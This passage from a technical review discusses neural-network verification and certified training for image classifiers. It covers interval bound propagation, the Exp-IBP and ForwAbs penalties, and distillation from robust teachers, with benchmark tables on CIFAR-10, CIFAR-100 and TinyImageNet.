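α,β-CROWN, which combines these techniques on a graphics processor, won the competition in both years. In the main track of 2026 it settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry that uses similar linear bounds without branching, managed 544 proofs. It had results on fewer benchmarks, so branching does not account for the whole difference.

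The largest network in the competition was VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters. But it appeared in only 18 problems, some of which let the attacker change only one pixel. Other networks with more than 60 million parameters had only two to five inputs. The residual networks for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which have thousands of inputs, had between 2.5 and 3.8 million parameters. The vision transformers had fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255.

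Verification can run out of time even on networks trained to be easy to verify. Ladner and colleagues report results for seven-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. At 2/255, α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% of images for the wider network and ran out of time on another 14.33%, so the network's true robust accuracy is between 60.3% and 74.6%. At 8/255, it certified only 34.60% and ran out of time on about 1.3%.

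Bugs in a verifier's code or rounding errors can also make its proof wrong. In 2026 the organisers of a verifier competition counted one wrong or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN and 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth.

None of the benchmarks they describe uses an adversarially trained wide residual network at 8/255, the kind that Qin and colleagues compared with LLR. The LLR networks use softplus, so they have no linear regions. Linear relaxation could still enclose each softplus unit between two lines, but the networks' size and depth would probably make the bounds too loose to be useful.

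## Does certified training make networks more linear, and does that help against attacks?

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead of the loss that an attack finds. It can prevent catastrophic overfitting, and at very large perturbation radii it has produced small networks that are more robust than those trained with ten-step PGD. It is still unclear whether linearity is the reason. The experiments measured how tight the bounds were but not how linear the loss was, and a network can be exactly linear and still have loose bounds.

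### Interval bound propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) takes less computation than the linear relaxations that verifiers use, because it stores only a lower and an upper bound for each unit. Suppose the inputs to a layer lie within $r$ of a centre $c$. Multiplying by the weights $W$ and adding the bias $b$ gives a new centre $Wc + b$ and a new half-width $|W|\,r$, where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. IBP then applies the activation function to both ends of each interval and passes the resulting intervals to the next layer.

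The calculation starts from the image with a half-width of $\varepsilon$ per pixel. It ends with a lower bound $m_i$ on the correct class's lead over each wrong class $i$. The IBP loss is the cross-entropy that these leads would give:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{IBP}}(x) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{-m_i}\Big).$$

Computing the bound takes about two forward passes. The bound is never below the worst-case loss in the ball, so training on it penalises a high loss anywhere in the ball, including at points that an attack misses.

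Interval bound propagation (IBP) gives loose bounds because it doesn't track how units depend on each other. For example, if two hidden units both copy an input $x$ in [−1, 1] and the output subtracts one from the other, the output is always 0. IBP uses only each hidden unit's range, [−1, 1], so it bounds the output by [−2, 2]. A linear relaxation keeps each unit as a function of $x$, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.

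Now suppose the correct class's lead in a two-class problem is this output plus 3. The true loss is 0.05 at every input, and the IBP loss is 0.31. If both hidden units compute $10x$ instead, the output does not change, but the lower bound on the lead falls to −17 and the IBP loss rises to 17. Local linearity therefore does not by itself give tight interval bounds. The example also shows that training can greatly reduce the IBP loss without changing the function.

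### Why loose bounds train better than tight ones

Jovanović and colleagues found that tighter bounds produced less certifiable networks, contrary to what one might expect. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with five relaxations, using the same relaxation for training and certification at a radius of 0.3. The tightness scores come from an ordinarily trained network, and higher scores mean tighter bounds.

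| Relaxation | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

IBP also had the highest certified accuracy in four of the five other comparisons. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it reached 29.0%, while the three other methods that fitted in memory reached between 20.0% and 24.3%.

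This is a failure of optimisation. hBox, which uses intervals only for units that can switch between on and off, is never looser than IBP. The best possible hBox network must therefore be at least as certifiable as the best IBP network, but training does not find it. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss surface over the weights.

One is discontinuity. If both hidden units in the example instead compute $\max(0, x + w)$, where $w$ is a trainable weight, then hBox's lower bound on the output is $-1-w$ for $w$ between −1 and 1. Once $w$ reaches 1, both units are always on and the bound jumps from −2 to the exact value, 0. Just below the jump, the bound gets worse as $w$ increases, so gradient training reduces $w$ and moves away from the better bound.

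The other is what they call sensitivity, the complexity of the formula that links the bounds to the weights. IBP bounds are piecewise linear in the first layer's weights. CROWN and DeepZ bounds are ratios of polynomials, whose worst-case degree is 60,000 in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Such functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

In their most controlled test, they artificially widened the intervals before every ReLU. With a smooth loss, progressively widening them lowered certified accuracy from 85.4% to 13.4%, so tightness does help when nothing else changes. They then built slightly tighter versions whose bounds jump as the weights change. At one intermediate width, certified accuracy was 80.0% with the smooth version, 81.8% with a version that had few jumps, and 57.0% with one that had very many. The benefit of the extra tightness therefore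 outweighed the harm from a few jumps, but the harm from very many jumps was much larger than that benefit.

### More attack steps, smaller bounds

Adversarial training with stronger attacks seems to shrink a network's intervals, even though it never computes them. In *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024) measured the IBP loss of seven-layer convolutional networks (CNN-7) after 160 epochs of training on CIFAR-10.

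| Training attack | IBP loss, 8/255 | IBP loss, 16/255 | IBP loss, 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 1,910,000 | 2,930,000 | 3,310,000 |
| PGD, 5 steps | 1,720,000 | 1,010,000 | 213,000 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 979,000 | 357,000 | 26,000 |

They attribute the decline to multi-step attacks making networks more locally linear, which tightens the bounds. Earlier work supports the claim that these attacks make networks more linear. But greater linearity does not always tighten the bounds, as the two copying units show, and the paper does not measure linearity. Another possible reason for the decline is that the networks became less responsive to their inputs. Clean accuracy with ten-step PGD fell from 77.07% at 8/255 to 39.99% at 24/255, and a network whose outputs vary less can have smaller weights. Even the smallest loss in the table is far too large to certify an image.

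### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

Training on the IBP loss alone costs a lot of clean accuracy, because the network has to satisfy bounds that are much worse than anything an attacker can do. More recent methods mix the loss under attack, $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$, with the IBP loss. De Palma and colleagues concentrate on two mixtures:

$$\text{MTL-IBP: } (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\mathrm{IBP}}, \qquad \text{Exp-IBP: } \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}^{\,1-\alpha}\;\ell_{\mathrm{IBP}}^{\,\alpha}.$$

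At $\alpha = 0$ both are ordinary adversarial training, and at $\alpha = 1$ both are pure IBP training. For intermediate $\alpha$, the mixture lies between a lower and an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so it is not itself a bound in either direction.

The choice of mixture matters in deep networks because intervals widen with every layer. Before training, the average IBP loss at 24/255 was about 11,000 for a five-layer network (CNN-5), 870,000 for CNN-7 and $2.2 \times 10^{16}$ for a PreActResNet-18. With $\alpha = 10^{-8}$, the IBP term in MTL-IBP would start at 220 million on the PreActResNet-18. By the time the IBP loss had fallen to 10, the term would be one ten-millionth, too small to have any influence. De Palma and colleagues reduce this problem by raising both $\alpha$ and the radius of the bounds gradually from zero. In Exp-IBP with $\alpha = 0.02$, the same fall in IBP loss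 changes the IBP factor only from 2.1 to 1.05, so a single value of $\alpha$ can work throughout training.

They also propose a cheaper penalty, ForwAbs, for a network with $n$ layers:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{adv}} + \lambda\,\mathbf{1}^\top\bar\delta^{\,n}, \qquad \bar\delta^{\,1} = 2\varepsilon\,|W^1|\,\mathbf{1}, \qquad \bar\delta^{\,k} = |W^k|\,\bar\delta^{\,k-1}.$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The vector $\bar\delta^{\,n}$ holds the widths that the output intervals would have if every ReLU passed its input through unchanged. The true IBP widths are never larger. For the two copying units the result is 4, the full width of [−2, 2].

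Computing the penalty takes one forward pass through a copy of the network with the weights replaced by their absolute values and the activation functions removed. In a PreActResNet-18, the products of these absolute weights are so large that De Palma and colleagues set $\lambda$ to about $10^{-24}$ in one experiment. A strong L1 penalty on the weights did not reduce the IBP loss nearly as much as ForwAbs did, so ForwAbs does more than shrink each weight separately.

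### Preventing the collapse of single-step training

De Palma and colleagues first added MTL-IBP, Exp-IBP and ForwAbs to plain FGSM training. They trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 30 epochs. FGSM training alone collapsed about halfway through at a perturbation radius of 8/255 and by the third epoch at 24/255. Each of the three methods prevented the collapse at both radii. Exp-IBP did so only by driving the IBP loss very low, which left it less robust than the other two at 8/255 but more robust at 24/255. With softplus in place of ReLU, all three also prevented collapse at 24/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

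They chose the settings by trying a range directly on the test images, and plotted the weakest ones that worked. The experiment therefore shows that suitable settings exist, but not how easy they are to find in advance.

For their main comparison, they added the methods to N-FGSM, tuned them on separate validation images and tested them with AutoAttack. N-FGSM training collapses at large radii on some of these networks. The results below are averages over five runs on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 24/255.

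| Training | PreActResNet-18 | CNN-7 | CNN-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM with Exp-IBP | 13.67% | 14.50% | 15.26% |
| N-FGSM with ForwAbs | 12.92% | 14.98% | 14.36% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 12.39% | 13.29% | 12.94% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 15.83% | 16.03% | 15.28% |

Both methods beat five-step PGD on every network. Their leads on PreActResNet-18 are small compared with the variation between runs and could be due to chance, but they are clearer on the smaller networks. Exp-IBP improves as the network gets shallower and matches ten-step PGD on CNN-5, which would be expected if wide intervals limit its performance.

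ForwAbs added little to the training time of N-FGSM on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP took slightly less time than five-step PGD, and ten-step PGD took almost twice as long as five-step PGD.

The methods were much less successful elsewhere. With settings tuned for 24/255, they lost a lot of robustness at 12/255 on the PreActResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 they stopped the collapse at 20/255 and above, but on average they were less robust than N-FGSM at every smaller radius. On SVHN, N-FGSM alone never collapsed, but adding MTL-IBP caused a collapse at 12/255. De Palma and colleagues therefore dropped MTL-IBP from their later experiments.

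Early stopping is a simpler remedy. It keeps the network from the epoch with the best accuracy under 50-step PGD on held-out images. On CIFAR-10 at 20/255, this raised N-FGSM's accuracy under AutoAttack from 10.34% to 12.80%, still below the 15.88% of Exp-IBP and the 14.22% of ForwAbs at the end of training. On CIFAR-100 at 24/255, N-FGSM with early stopping reached 4.34%, slightly more than Exp-IBP or ForwAbs. But early stopping requires a 50-step attack after every epoch, which takes a lot of compute.

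### Large radii and near-constant networks

The strongest results for certified training come from the 160-epoch runs on CNN-7, where the radius grows slowly over the first half of training. All robust accuracies are measured under AutoAttack. Exp-IBP and ForwAbs again use N-FGSM as their attack.

| Training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 | CIFAR-10, 24/255 | Clean, for 24/255 | CIFAR-100, 24/255 |
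|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 37.76% | 7.13% | 0.23% | 57.46% | 0.02% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 37.32% | 18.19% | 11.47% | 49.31% | 5.52% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 40.14% | 21.13% | 15.14% | 39.99% | 6.15% |
| ForwAbs | 37.92% | 17.61% | 14.39% | 30.15% | 4.31% |
| Exp-IBP | 38.44% | 20.72% | 14.79% | 23.03% | 3.25% |
| IBP alone | 29.43% | 21.72% | 16.73% | 23.51% | 3.78% |

Training with IBP alone uses no attacks, yet at 24/255 it produces a network 1.6 points more robust than training with ten-step PGD does. At 16/255 its lead is 0.6 points, which is within the uncertainty of the averages. The comparison at 24/255 is unusually secure because interval bounds certify the IBP network on 16.56% of the test images, which is more than the PGD network's 15.14% accuracy under attack. A stronger attack could only lower the PGD result.

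Exp-IBP can also use a stronger attack. With five-step PGD in place of N-FGSM, its accuracy at 24/255 rose from 14.79% to 16.45%.

However, these are not useful classifiers. A classifier that always gives the same answer would score 10% on CIFAR-10 under any attack, and the IBP network gets fewer than a quarter of clean images right. Its IBP loss at 24/255 is 2.22, which guarantees only a small improvement over the loss of $\log 10 \approx 2.30$ from giving every class the same probability. On CIFAR-100, the IBP network has a loss of 4.45, compared with $\log 100 \approx 4.61$, and a clean accuracy of 7.29%.

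At the usual radius of 8/255, the order reverses, and pure IBP training is almost 11 points less robust than ten-step PGD. It also classifies 39.37% of clean images correctly, compared with 77.07% for PGD. Exp-IBP is more competitive, with 38.44% robust accuracy and 76.30% clean accuracy, but it improves on plain N-FGSM by less than a point.

Clean accuracy fell partly because De Palma and colleagues tuned the methods for robustness alone. In a separate test at 20/255 on CIFAR-10, weaker settings reduced the collapse of a PreActResNet-18 without much loss of clean accuracy. ForwAbs was sensitive to the value of $\lambda$. A value that had worked on the PreActResNet-18 led to signs of collapse on a different split of the data, and the team had to raise it a hundredfold.

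### Comparison with a linearity penalty

De Palma and colleagues compared these methods with ELLE-A, the variant of the ELLE linearity penalty that You and Lee also tested. They again used a PreActResNet-18 and the N-FGSM attack, but at radii up to 24/255, compared with 8/255 in the other independent comparisons. ELLE-A prevented the collapse on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN.

On CIFAR-10 at 20/255 and above, all three bound-based methods were at least as robust as ELLE-A, and Exp-IBP was more robust. ForwAbs was competitive with ELLE-A at every radius and trained faster. On CIFAR-100, however, ELLE-A was clearly more robust than the bound-based methods at all radii. De Palma and colleagues suggest that the network may be too small to keep its bounds tight and stay robust with 100 classes. On SVHN the methods were close, except for MTL-IBP, which collapsed. ELLE-A generally reduced clean accuracy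 less than the bound-based methods did.

ELLE-A's running time fell between those of ForwAbs and Exp-IBP. The order may depend on the hardware, because ELLE-A evaluates three sets of images together and newer graphics cards do this faster.

### Linearity or just smaller changes?

The evidence that certified training makes the loss more linear is indirect. Collapse requires a highly non-linear loss, and reducing interval bounds prevents collapse, so reducing them presumably keeps the loss closer to linear. It is much less clear whether linearity explains the gains over multi-step training.

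A short calculation, which the paper does not contain, shows why ForwAbs cannot separate linearity from slope. At any input, the gradient of logit $i$ is a product of the weight matrices with zeros in place of the units that are off. Removing those zeros and taking absolute values can only increase the total, so

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla f_i(x')\|_1 \le \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bar\delta^{\,n}_i \quad \text{for every } x'.$$

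The logit can therefore move by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\bar\delta^{\,n}_i$ within the ball, and its linearity error is at most $\bar\delta^{\,n}_i$. Reducing the penalty tightens the limits on both slope and non-linearity, so either could be responsible for the added robustness. ForwAbs also penalises steep linear functions, which a pure linearity penalty does not penalise, and pairs of large weights whose effects on the output cancel.

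The IBP loss has the same ambiguity. When it is small, the true loss must stay between zero and that small value throughout the ball. A ridge that an attack misses would raise the bound, so training would remove it. But a ridge of height 10 could exist without raising an IBP loss of several thousand. At 8/255, the IBP loss was still 49,000 for the Exp-IBP network and 20,500 for the ForwAbs network, so neither bound could have revealed such a ridge. Any benefit there probably came from making the networks respond less strongly to their inputs overall.

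Smaller bounds did not consistently mean more robustness either. At 8/255, ForwAbs had an IBP loss 48 times lower than ten-step PGD but was 2.2 points less robust. The CIFAR-100 result also suggests this, since ELLE-A did better there and targets non-linearity without requiring small intervals. Finding out how much linearity contributes would require measuring the linearity error and the gradient on these networks, and comparing networks with similar gradients but different linearity errors.

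### Learning from a robust teacher

Mixed losses can also be used for certification, their original purpose. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) improves them by distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. The teacher is a CNN-7 trained with ten-step PGD. The student has the same architecture and is trained with CC-IBP, a loss that mixes the correct class's leads over the other classes under attack with IBP lower bounds on those leads, then computes the cross-entropy.

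The student also has to match the teacher's features, the activations just before the last layer. Let $t_i$ be the teacher's feature $i$ on the clean image. For the student, take feature $i$ under attack and move it a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards its lower and upper IBP bounds, which gives an interval from $l_i$ to $u_i$. The added penalty is proportional to

$$\sum_i \max\left\{(l_i - t_i)^2,\; (u_i - t_i)^2\right\}.$$

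The target is the same for every perturbation of an image, so the penalty favours features that stay constant across the ball. This is stricter than requiring them to change linearly.

The table gives averages over six runs. The certified accuracies come from branch and bound, with up to 10 minutes per image.

| Dataset and radius | Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
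| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | With teacher | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | With teacher | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | With teacher | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
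| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | With teacher | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

The teacher helps most at small radii. At 8/255 it adds one percentage point of clean accuracy, while the changes in robustness are within the uncertainty. Teachers trained only on clean images gave worse results, so the student gains something from the teacher's robustness.

The student is easier to certify than the teacher. At 8/255, the teacher has 78.16% clean accuracy and 41.62% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier could not certify any of the first 500 test images for it. For the student, it certified 35.8% of them. The student's clean accuracy is 23 points lower than the teacher's.

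De Palma tuned the networks on the same images used for testing, as is common in this field. The baseline had the same advantage, but the absolute figures are probably slightly optimistic. He also points out that branch and bound is too slow to certify images one by one in a real-time system.

### The gap at 8/255

In De Palma's comparison on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SortNet has the highest certified accuracy, 40.39%, with 54.84% clean accuracy. Instead of ReLU layers, it uses an architecture in which no output can change by more than the largest change to any pixel, so a correct prediction is safe whenever the correct class leads by more than $2\varepsilon$. The best ReLU network is a student from the distillation experiments, with 35.52% certified and 55.13% clean accuracy.

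The best empirical result on RobustBench in May 2026, 73.71%, is 33.3 points above the best certified result and 38.2 points above the best certified result for a ReLU network.

Much of this difference comes from scale and data. Among networks trained only on CIFAR-10 images, RobustBench's 2020 entry of 57.14% is 16.8 points above SortNet. The CNN-7 teacher, about as small as the certified networks, is only 1.2 points above SortNet and 6.1 above its student. A teacher tuned for its own robustness might do somewhat better.

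De Palma reports that generated images also improve SortNet, so extra data may narrow part of the gap. Scaling up certified ReLU networks is harder, because interval bounds grow quickly with depth. Jovanović and colleagues note that larger networks improve certified training only marginally.
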